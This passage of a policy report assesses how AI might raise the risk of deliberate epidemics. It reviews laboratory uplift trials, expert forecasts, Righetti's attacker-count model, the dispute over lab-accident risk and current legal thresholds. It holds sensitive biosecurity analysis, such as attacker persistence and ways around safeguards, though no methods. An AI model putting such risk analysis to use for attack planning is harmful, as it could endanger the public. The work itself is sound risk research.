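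Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, discusses this problem in an essay for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. He proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to cover the models released in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of a leading benchmark. He says a shortage of skilled staff is the greater obstacle.

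His proposal depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards if it still controls the model, but not if the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it. For open-weight models, the trial would have to come before release, or the developer would need a wide margin of safety.

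### The missing trial of experienced users

As of mid-2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measured how much AI helps people with laboratory experience. This gap is important because trained biologists might benefit more than novices from the same model, since they are more likely to recognise a wrong answer, ask a useful follow-up question and carry out the advice correctly. They would also need less help to do something dangerous.

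Evidence from written tasks gives some support to this concern. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from AI than students did, though the differences were not statistically significant. Anthropic's later trials found that AI clearly improved the plans of people with PhDs. But experts have less to learn, and a model that saves them time may not enable them to do anything new. Only a laboratory trial could show whether experts' improved plans lead to better results.

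Righetti explains why trials with teams of experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of a standard procedure. A realistic test of what experts could do with dangerous biology would also need strict oversight.

A trial could begin with people whose experience falls between that of novices and experts. Active Site suggests extending its method to PhD students, who could attempt the same harmless tasks as the novices. More of them would probably succeed, so a trial of the same size could measure a moderate effect more precisely. It would test whether laboratory experience increases the benefit people get from AI, but it would not show whether AI helps experts create something new.

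## What experts expect and how far to trust it

Until laboratory trials have tested current models, regulators who want a probability have to rely partly on what experts expect. Experts who issue public warnings choose their own wording and often give no number. In surveys, experts all answer the same question, so readers can see how much they disagree and sometimes whether they were right.

### Amodei's two to three years

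Wasil and colleagues cited a July 2023 Senate hearing for the worries of "many AI experts." The three witnesses were the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The estimate of two to three years matches Amodei's testimony.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts of whether AI could help with steps towards biological harm that require specialised knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could help with some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei then extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years, and saw a "substantial risk" that, without appropriate guardrails, they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". That could greatly increase the number of people technically able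 to carry out a large-scale attack.

This prediction was about what AI would be able to do between July 2025 and July 2026. Amodei did not predict an attack or say how probable a "substantial risk" was.

Amodei's prediction lost some of its detail as others repeated it. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his spoken testimony without the condition about guardrails. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the early end of his range, "as little as two years". Wasil and colleagues attributed the worry to many experts. Their paper appeared in 2024, so a reader counting from then would expect the danger in 2026 or 2027, a year later than Amodei did.

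Amodei based his dates on the pace of AI progress. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model grew two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient each year. Multiplying the three, which he suggested as a rough measure of a system's power, gives growth of at least 32-fold over two years and at most 8,000-fold over three. Growth on that scale makes much better models likely, but it does not show how good a model must be to supply all the missing knowledge. Amodei described the biological study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. He had good reason not to publish the details, but without them outsiders could not check this part of his argument.

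By July 2026, models had outscored expert virologists on a difficult test, and Zhang and colleagues had found that models greatly helped novices with computer-based tasks. But nobody had publicly shown that a model could supply everything an attacker would need. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear uplift, even though its participants used models without the usual biology filters. However, it took place at the start of Amodei's period, so it doesn't show what the models of 2026 could do.

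Even if those models also lacked the ability, Amodei's forecast would not have been unreasonable. If "substantial risk" meant 30% and a sceptic would have said 5%, then Amodei gave a 70% chance that the ability would not appear, and the sceptic gave 95%. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should, if the ability did not appear, give the sceptic's view a probability of 58%. Because a vague warning is so hard to refute, it should carry little weight in setting a numerical limit.

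### Later warnings and doubts

Concern extends beyond AI companies. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025) warns that advances in AI for biology are "likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm, by giving them easier access to knowledge and help with troubleshooting. A joint statement like this is good evidence that its supporters agree on the direction of change but poor evidence of its size, since someone who expects a slight effect and someone who expects a catastrophe could both support the same sentence.

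In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column about the private fears of AI leaders, the main concern is that anyone can adapt open models beyond the reach of regulators. The column accepts that creating a new pathogen currently takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments, but claims that AI speeds up all of this. That may be true of some research, but the 2025 trial gives the claim only weak support for novices doing physical work. Fears expressed in private are also difficult for others to assess.

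Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, has warned that only "a very small tweak" separates some work on gene therapy from making a virus more harmful. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), which quotes him, notes that he has since founded a company to detect biological threats. The company could benefit if governments took the threat more seriously, though Jha may well have founded it because he was already worried. Amodei's incentives are mixed too. He asked Congress for mandatory safety tests and accepted that they might slow AI development considerably, which could hurt his business, but a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small competitor.

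Sceptics may have interests too. Some members of Peppin's group worked for AI developers, which have commercial reasons to oppose strict rules. That does not refute their criticism of the evidence. But they gave no probability, so it is hard to tell whether they also disagreed with worried experts about the size of the danger.

A person can hold parts of both positions. Kevin Esvelt has warned about engineered pandemics for years, although his 2025 trial found no benefit from AI. Someone could accept Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's doubts about novices and still worry about what AI offers trained scientists.

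### A survey with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh. The institute published the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The respondents then considered 13 hypothetical AI abilities, including a language model matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. On that assumption, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

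"Human-caused" is broader than "deliberate". When the Institute asked a similar question in a later survey, it explicitly counted laboratory accidents, so the 0.3% figure should not be read as the probability of a terrorist attack.

The Institute calls 0.3% the "baseline", but the question did not describe a world without AI. Respondents had to allow for whatever AI they expected by 2028, including some chance that a model would match the virologists. For a single respondent who gave both median answers, consistency would require:

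0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the probability that a model matches the best team by early 2026, and r is the 2028 risk if no model does. If p is 10%, r is about 0.17%. The risk if a model does match the team is then nine times r, although the published figures suggest a fivefold increase. If p is above 20%, r would have to be negative, so the two answers would contradict each other.

Only part of the increase to 1.5% reflects the effect of that one ability, because someone who learns that a model has matched the best virologists will also infer that AI has advanced quickly in other ways.

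In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus in a laboratory. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly less than for a model that scored highly on a written test. This is surprising, because practical ability among so many people should be more alarming than a test score. The experts may have thought that a model with that score could also help trained scientists, or help with other viruses. They may also have been unable to distinguish reliably between risks of this size.

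The experts were optimistic about safeguards. Their median estimate in the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments and companies adopted a package of measures, so they expected the package to remove about nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3%. Under the package, developers would have to keep the parameters of leading models private and protect the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Nobody has tested the experts' estimate, and capable open-weight models already exist.

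### The ability arrived early

Most respondents did not expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. In a study by the Institute and SecureBio, OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The Institute thinks models have probably also reached another of the hypothetical abilities, performing well on long written questions about biological threats. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* notes the same error in timing.

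A later survey gives no sign that experts raised their estimates of the yearly risk fivefold, to 1.5%, once a model had passed the test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median was again 0.3% among 77 people who answered a similar question after August 2025. The estimate was no higher even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. However, the two groups were different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result.

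The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, or from one in 20,000 to one in 100, so some of these people considered the danger 200 times as great as others did. The median doesn't show this disagreement. It can also be far below the average, because a few high answers can raise an average considerably. If five experts answered 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median would be 0.3%, but their average would be 2.3%. News reports that call the median expert "the average expert" can therefore mislead readers.

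### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Experts rarely learn whether their estimates of biological risk were right. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered a partial check. The 77 respondents (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) had predicted what share of novices would complete all three core laboratory tasks, which was the trial's main result.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI | Ratio of the two |
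| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All these median forecasts were too high. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the actual success rates, possibly because they had forgotten how difficult familiar tasks are for beginners. Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters were the most accurate group, followed by the biosecurity experts, but none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant.

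The ranking also depends on what the forecasts are for. The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but their medians imply that AI would double the rate. The virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third, which is nearer to the trial's result. A regulator interested in uplift would care more about the increase from AI than about the success rate of people who had only the internet.

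Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change was reasonable, even though the result had surprised most of them, because the trial covered only novices using mid-2025 models.

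The respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. Assuming that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a fivefold uplift in a laboratory would be a serious warning, but that most of the obstacles to an outbreak would remain.

The respondents' answers were closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results. Some may simply have moved towards the group, which would not make the median more reliable.

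The median forecast for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters were assuming slow progress. Earlier respondents made a similar assumption about the virology test and were wrong by years. Experts have expected too much of AI in the laboratory and too little on written tests, so regulators cannot correct expert forecasts by adjusting them all in the same direction.

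### Superforecasters and biological catastrophe

If superforecasters predict better than specialists, regulators might prefer their estimates. In the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 170 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists, forecast the risk of catastrophes, discussed their reasons in teams and then revised their answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's estimates of biological danger as probably the best in the world, because some participants had proven records and the group heard from experts and had incentives to do well.

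The best available estimates may still be poor. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did. The exception was catastrophe from natural pathogens, where the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 0.85%. Only 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey of these questions, and seven completed the last. The organisers had recruited some of them because they studied catastrophic risks, and people who choose that subject may be more worried than other biologists.

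Superforecasters are sometimes more worried about AI than experts are. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents mostly expected critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks to cause such an event, followed by military systems. They placed deliberate human use of AI as a weapon lower. These answers do not measure biological risk, but they are a reason to distinguish general concern about AI from concern about biology.

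### The Lugar survey

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), the American senator Richard Lugar asked experts separately about the risk of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. He did not ask anyone for the combined probability, although people often cite the survey as evidence that experts saw a 50% chance of an attack within five years.

| Type of attack | Median, five years | Average, five years | Median, ten years |
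| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% |
| Radiological | 25% | 27.1% | 40% |

Lugar wrote that these answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years, without explaining how he reached the figure. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), Booker, Baxter and Scouras report that no combination of the medians or averages produces it. One simple calculation comes close. If the four types of attack were independent, the median answers would give:

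1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%

Lugar himself pointed out that the risks are not independent, since one group might try several weapons. The same four medians are therefore compatible with a combined risk between 25% and 60%.

The biological question concerned a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities", and Lugar did not say how many deaths would count. Answers for the next five years ranged from zero to 89%. For chemical weapons, the median estimate was 15% over both five and ten years, which implies no added risk in the second five years. The two medians come from slightly different groups of respondents, but the result still suggests that the answers were rough impressions.

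Lugar sent the survey to 132 people whose opinions he valued, and 85 replied. He had helped create the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons, and he wanted to draw attention to the threat. He tried to include people from both left and right, and he warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored the warning. They also note that most respondents answered every question, so specialists in one kind of weapon were probably guessing about others.

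None of the attacks had happened by 2024, according to Booker and colleagues. This is much stronger evidence against the combined figure, for which the survey became known, than against the biological one. If the risk of a biological attack had stayed at 10% in every five-year period, the chance of none in 20 years would be 66%. If the combined risk had stayed at 50%, the chance of no attack of any kind would be only 6%. The respondents had not forecast that far ahead, so these calculations extend their estimates beyond the period they covered.

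### Very small probabilities

The biological estimates are even harder to check when they fall well below 1%, because decades without an epidemic are consistent with a wide range of small risks. A good forecasting record does not solve this problem, because someone could do very well in many tournaments without being able to tell a risk of one in 300 from one in 100,000. These tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% scores 0.01 worse on average than one who says 50%. Saying 0.3% when the true probability is 0.001% worsens the average score by only about 0.000009, even though the estimate is 300 times too high.

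The form of the question can matter even more. When researchers asked the public for the odds of human extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. People who see a percentage scale may think mainly of numbers from 1 to 99. Experts may be less susceptible to this effect, but they are not necessarily immune.

### Checking a claim about expert concern

A regulator could put these questions to anyone who cites expert concern as a reason for a limit:

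- Whom did the researchers invite, and who declined? A survey about biological attacks needs people who understand terrorism and public health as well as biologists. Several surveys by one organisation are also not fully independent evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute even helped Righetti with the survey behind his own risk estimate.
- What event did the experts have in mind? The question should state the number of deaths and the period, and whether accidents count.
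- Did the answer depend on a condition? If so, the regulator needs to know whether the condition has since come true, and whether the experts changed their estimates when it did.
- What would the expert gain if people believed the claim? An interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, not a reason to dismiss the argument.
- Which earlier predictions can anyone check? Success at predicting test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting laboratory work, and neither shows that a person can predict an attack.
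- How did the experts express very small probabilities? The researchers could ask for both odds and percentages, and ask respondents to explain any large difference. They should publish the full range of answers with the reasoning behind them, because a median of 0.3% is compatible with a quarter of the group believing that the risk is below one in 20,000.

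## Turning test results into a yearly probability

If a laboratory trial found that AI enabled one more novice in ten to make a virus, a regulator would still not know how much more likely an epidemic had become. Hardly anyone who can make a virus wants to release one, and an attack can fail even if the laboratory work succeeds. A risk model estimates each of these factors separately and multiplies the results. It is a more detailed version of the formula N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is their chance of success, and h is their average harm.

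Righetti built such a model for GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage advanced AI. It covers only lone attackers, meaning up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who make and release a virus to cause an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Because the model leaves out organised groups, states, toxins and bacteria, Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on total biological risk.

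### Six factors

Righetti's formula is:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Factor | What it measures | Estimate for science graduates | Top of range ÷ bottom | Available evidence, in Righetti's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | People with the relevant education who can afford the equipment | 20 million | 4 | High |
| L | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 1% | 40 | Low |
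| O | Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 26% to 50% | 7 | Medium |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 100 | Low |
| E | Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 4 | Low |
| D | Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 100 | High |

He estimates A, L, O and R separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, for science graduates (anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and for everyone else. The ranges are his 90% intervals.

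L depends on how long people keep trying. Drawing on terrorism cases and a survey, Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median forecaster in the survey gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few who keep going for at least a year. To raise L by much, AI would have to help the larger group who would otherwise give up within three to six months.

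Righetti's text defines O as the share who overcome real-world obstacles, such as detection by the police, but several tables label it the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The text's definition must be the right one, because Righetti gives PhDs a higher value on the grounds that they are better able to overcome these obstacles. The value for graduates is 33% in the summary, 26% in later tables and 50% in the text. Righetti explains the 50% as an upward adjustment, since someone who has succeeded at difficult laboratory work is probably more capable than the average graduate.

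### From a trial result to an epidemic risk

Righetti's main scenario combines two test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. In a separate trial, AI lets graduates write an attack plan that judges from the national security community score at 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in RAND's early trial. The scenario assumes that nobody has added new safeguards in response.

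The table multiplies the rounded inputs from Righetti's summary. In cells with two numbers, the first is the baseline and the second is the AI scenario.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people | 20,100, 40,200 | 66,000, 726,000 | 66,000, 660,000 |
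| Would try, per million per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060, 0.0121 | 0.0020, 0.0436 | 0.0007, 0.0132 |

In the baseline, the three groups together carry out an expected 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.17%. In the AI scenario, the expected number of attacks rises to 0.069 a year and the epidemic risk to 1.4%.

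Righetti's own estimate of the yearly probability is 0.15% at baseline (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and about 1.0% with AI uplift (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Even the low end of the baseline interval is 20 times one in 100,000.

Taking the label for O literally would change the success rates to 33% for PhDs and 67% for the other groups. By coincidence, the baseline epidemic risk would still be 0.17%, because the drop in capable PhDs would offset the rise in capable people in the other groups. But the total number of capable people would rise from about 152,000 to 278,000, so the error would affect any calculation that used that total.

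The ten extra percentage points in the laboratory trial would alone raise the epidemic risk from 0.17% to 0.57%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions about indirect effects. He assumes that AI would also double the laboratory success of PhDs, which brings the risk to 0.69%, and multiply the third group's by ten, which brings it to 0.81%. Finally, he doubles the share of people without PhDs who would try, because an attack would seem more likely to succeed. That brings the risk to 1.4%. The size of each step depends on the order in which the changes are applied, since the factors multiply one another.

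Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the people who had only just become capable, so the better attack plans do not change any number in the table.

He also applies the full ten points to L, even though he estimates that only 32% of real attackers would keep working for the three months given to everyone in the imagined trial. If AI added ten points to the success rate of that 32% and nothing to anyone else's, L would rise by about three points, and the epidemic risk would be 0.30% instead of 0.57%. People who worked for longer than three months might gain more than ten points, so the risk could be between these two figures or above both.

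AI models from mid-2025 probably did not reach the ten-point mark. The upper end of the confidence interval in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was 6.9 points in AI's favour. Adding 6.9 points to L and changing nothing else would give a yearly epidemic risk of 0.45%. This conversion is rough because the trial used harmless, separate tasks and lasted only eight weeks.

### Why the simulation gives different numbers

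Righetti ran 100,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked a random value for each factor from its range and multiplied the values together. His headline figures are medians, the middle results of these simulations.

A single multiplication gives a different answer because the ranges are lopsided. Righetti puts deaths in an epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. On the log-normal curve he uses, the median for that range is one million. The 2.5 million is close to the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice his median of 2,000. The number of capable people differs for a similar reason. The rounded inputs give 152,000, while the median simulation gives 89,000. Rounding and the inconsistent values of O account for some of the remaining differences.

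A regulator who needs a single probability should use the average of the simulated risks, not the median. If Righetti's simulated risks follow a log-normal distribution, their averages are about 0.35% in the baseline and 2.6% with AI, each more than twice the median.

### The share who would try

R, the share of people who would try in a given year, adds the most uncertainty to the epidemic risk, because the top of Righetti's range is 100 times the bottom. D is just as uncertain, but it affects only the number of deaths and can be estimated from records of many natural epidemics. No comparable record exists for R, since nobody is known to have carried out the kind of attack the model describes.

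Righetti therefore looked for similar behaviour. One database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 of people pursuing biological agents, about half of whom appear to have had a science degree. He judged that a couple of such people might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which suggests a rate of about 0.01 per million graduates a year. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million people a year. His estimate for graduates, 0.03 per million, falls between the two. The forecasters' answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti found some of these unreasonably high and thought the forecasters who gave them might have misunderstood the question.

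Public records may omit many attempts. About eight ricin incidents have become public in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use the poison. Terrorist methods also spread by imitation, so a rate based on quiet decades could become far too low after one widely reported attack. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information could narrow the range. Outside researchers probably cannot narrow it much.

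The baseline depends most on the estimate for PhDs. They make up 13% of the capable people but account for about 70% of the expected attacks, because Righetti considers them ten times as likely to try as graduates. He reasons that they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had a PhD, but he is only one case.

R also has a large effect in combination with other factors. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness rises to one in a million instead. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

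### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it. Each reviewer gave a range for each factor, saw the estimate the model calculated from those ranges, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could also revise their answers after reading a summary of the group's views.

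The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 0.1% in the baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario, somewhat below Righetti's figures. The six specialists expected a smaller effect from AI than Righetti did. Their median rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while his estimate rose sevenfold. They also estimated that AI would increase the number of capable people to 350,000, compared with his 981,000.

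This agreement is weaker support for the model than it may seem. The reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so his numbers may have influenced theirs. He recruited the superforecasters from a larger survey that he had also used to estimate the inputs. One specialist, Rocco Casagrande, owns Gryphon Scientific, whose earlier work on dangerous pathogens informed Righetti's value for E. But Righetti deliberately chose specialists with different published views, and some of their ranges did not overlap. The medians show only that his estimates are not unusual among people who have studied the question.

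### The American assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk in 2006 and asked outside scientists to review its methods. The US National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. It also found the models needlessly complicated and far more detailed than the data could support. According to a letter that DHS attached to its response, the reviewers concluded that the government should discard the assessment.

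DHS objected that some of the recommendations went well beyond a review of methods. In a public statement, DHS promised to follow those it considered credible, substantiated and actionable.

Righetti's model avoids some of these faults. It has only six factors, and anyone can change the inputs in an online version. But its result, 1.05%, is still more precise than its data justify.

The reviewers also raised the more basic problem that the 2006 assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Unlike a machine part, which behaves the same when an engineer strengthens the part next to it, an attacker who meets an obstacle can look for another route.

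Suppose half of attackers use a method that succeeds 20% of the time and half use one that succeeds 10% of the time, for an average of 15%. A safeguard makes the better method impossible. If the attackers' choices stay fixed, the average falls to 5%. If everyone switches to the other method, it falls only to 10%, so a model that assumes fixed choices would double the apparent benefit of the safeguard. The same mistake is possible with AI, because someone refused by one chatbot can try another.

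Righetti's model includes one such reaction, in which attackers become more willing to try when success seems more likely. But he chose the size of that reaction himself, and the model leaves out how attackers might respond to safeguards.

### Once in 33 billion years

Two similar calculations can give very different results, as a dispute about laboratory accidents shows. The dispute concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them. Some scientists had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Two American researchers used official accident records to estimate the risk of a pandemic, and concluded that the work was too dangerous.

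In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), the virologist Ron Fouchier recalculated the risk of infection for workers in his Rotterdam laboratory. American records for 2004 to 2010 contained no laboratory infections with viruses, so he put the yearly risk for one worker below one in 70,000. He lowered it tenfold for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, then further for vaccination (65% effective) and antiviral drugs (80% effective), which brought it to about one in ten million.

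Earlier papers estimated a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak. Fouchier divided this by 100 because vaccinated and treated people would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that, with ten workers, an infection would spread beyond the first person less than once in 33 billion years. He called that risk negligible, comparing it with the planet's age of about five billion years.

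Together, Fouchier's six adjustments lower the estimate by a factor of almost three million. He acknowledged that the tenfold figure for cabinets, training and other precautions was an assumption and that nobody knew their true effect. The calculation also treats failures of the safeguards as independent, but a worker who does not notice an exposure receives neither drugs nor quarantine. If this happened in one exposure in 100, and the other figures stayed the same, the final risk would be about six times as high.

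Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, used official American statistics to estimate the yearly chance of an undetected or unreported infection at two in 1,000 per laboratory. Fouchier's figure for any infection was one in a million, which is 2,000 times lower. Neither figure includes the chance that the virus then spreads. In one illustration, Klotz multiplied a 0.03% chance of such an infection by a 10% chance that it would cause a pandemic, which gives three in 100,000. With a possible toll of 140 million, that comes to 4,200 expected deaths. Klotz considered the danger too great even if every laboratory were as safe as Fouchier said his was.

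Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, answered that Klotz had not justified how the numbers should change to reflect the laboratory's safety measures. This is a fair complaint, because the average laboratory's risk may differ from that of an unusually careful one. But Fouchier had not measured the combined effect of those measures either, and he worked in the field whose future was at stake.

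Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), whose estimate had started the exchange, pointed out in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* that the rule of three applies to a record with no infections. For the 2,044 laboratory-years in the American records, the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% a year, three times the limit Fouchier had used. They added that workers in several other countries had caught infections in high-security laboratories, and that many laboratory infections go unreported.

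The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) later made another estimate, relying largely on figures from Gryphon's study of such research. It put the chance of a pandemic at 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories working for ten years, or about one in 5.6 million per laboratory per year. This estimate is still about 6,000 times Fouchier's, even though his counted any spread to another person and this one counts only pandemics.

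All of them multiplied a chance of infection by a chance of spread. They disagreed about the inputs, and multiplying several uncertain inputs made their results differ enormously. Righetti's model has the same weakness, although he and his reviewers at least gave wide ranges.

### Uses of an uncertain estimate

A risk model can show what people disagree about. Klotz and Fouchier disagreed about whether the research was safe, and their calculations pointed to the narrower question of how much a laboratory's precautions reduce infections, which better records could help answer. Someone who rejects Righetti's 1% can also say which input they dispute and see how much changing it affects the result.

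The model also helps researchers decide what to measure. Trials with novices could narrow the range for L, and independent tests of safeguards could show how much protection they add. More work on the number of graduates would hardly help, since it is already one of the better-known inputs. A developer could also use the model before a trial to decide which result would require stronger safeguards, much as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

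Comparisons between scenarios are usually more reliable than the probabilities themselves. If everyone is ten times less willing to attack than Righetti thinks, the rounded inputs give an epidemic risk of 0.017% in the baseline and 0.14% with AI. Both are a tenth of the original figures, but AI still multiplies the risk by about eight. A regulator could therefore conclude, without knowing the exact risk, that such a model should have stronger safeguards.

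An error that affects only one group can change even the comparison. If PhDs were no more willing to attack than graduates are in the baseline, AI would raise the risk from 0.065% to 1.2%, an 18-fold increase. That would make the baseline less worrying and the effect of AI more worrying.

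## Where laws and company policies now draw the line

Legislators mostly use training computation to decide which developers of advanced AI have duties, and developers use their own capability thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards. Some laws also give figures for deaths and damage to define how severe an event must be to count. None of the main laws or company policies sets a maximum yearly probability for a biological attack.

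### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable. Developers of models in this category must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, and report serious incidents, but the compute threshold doesn't set how much risk is acceptable.

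The details on biological weapons are in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, including the risk of enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. This risk covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, as a chatbot might for novices, or significantly increase the harm they could do, as a design tool might for experts.

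For each risk, signatories define tiers based on what a model can do, and explain how they decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words rather than numbers, such as by calling the probability of a biological attack "low" and giving reasons. This is closer to a risk threshold than anything in the American state laws, but the developer still chooses the limit.

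### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The routes it lists include "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

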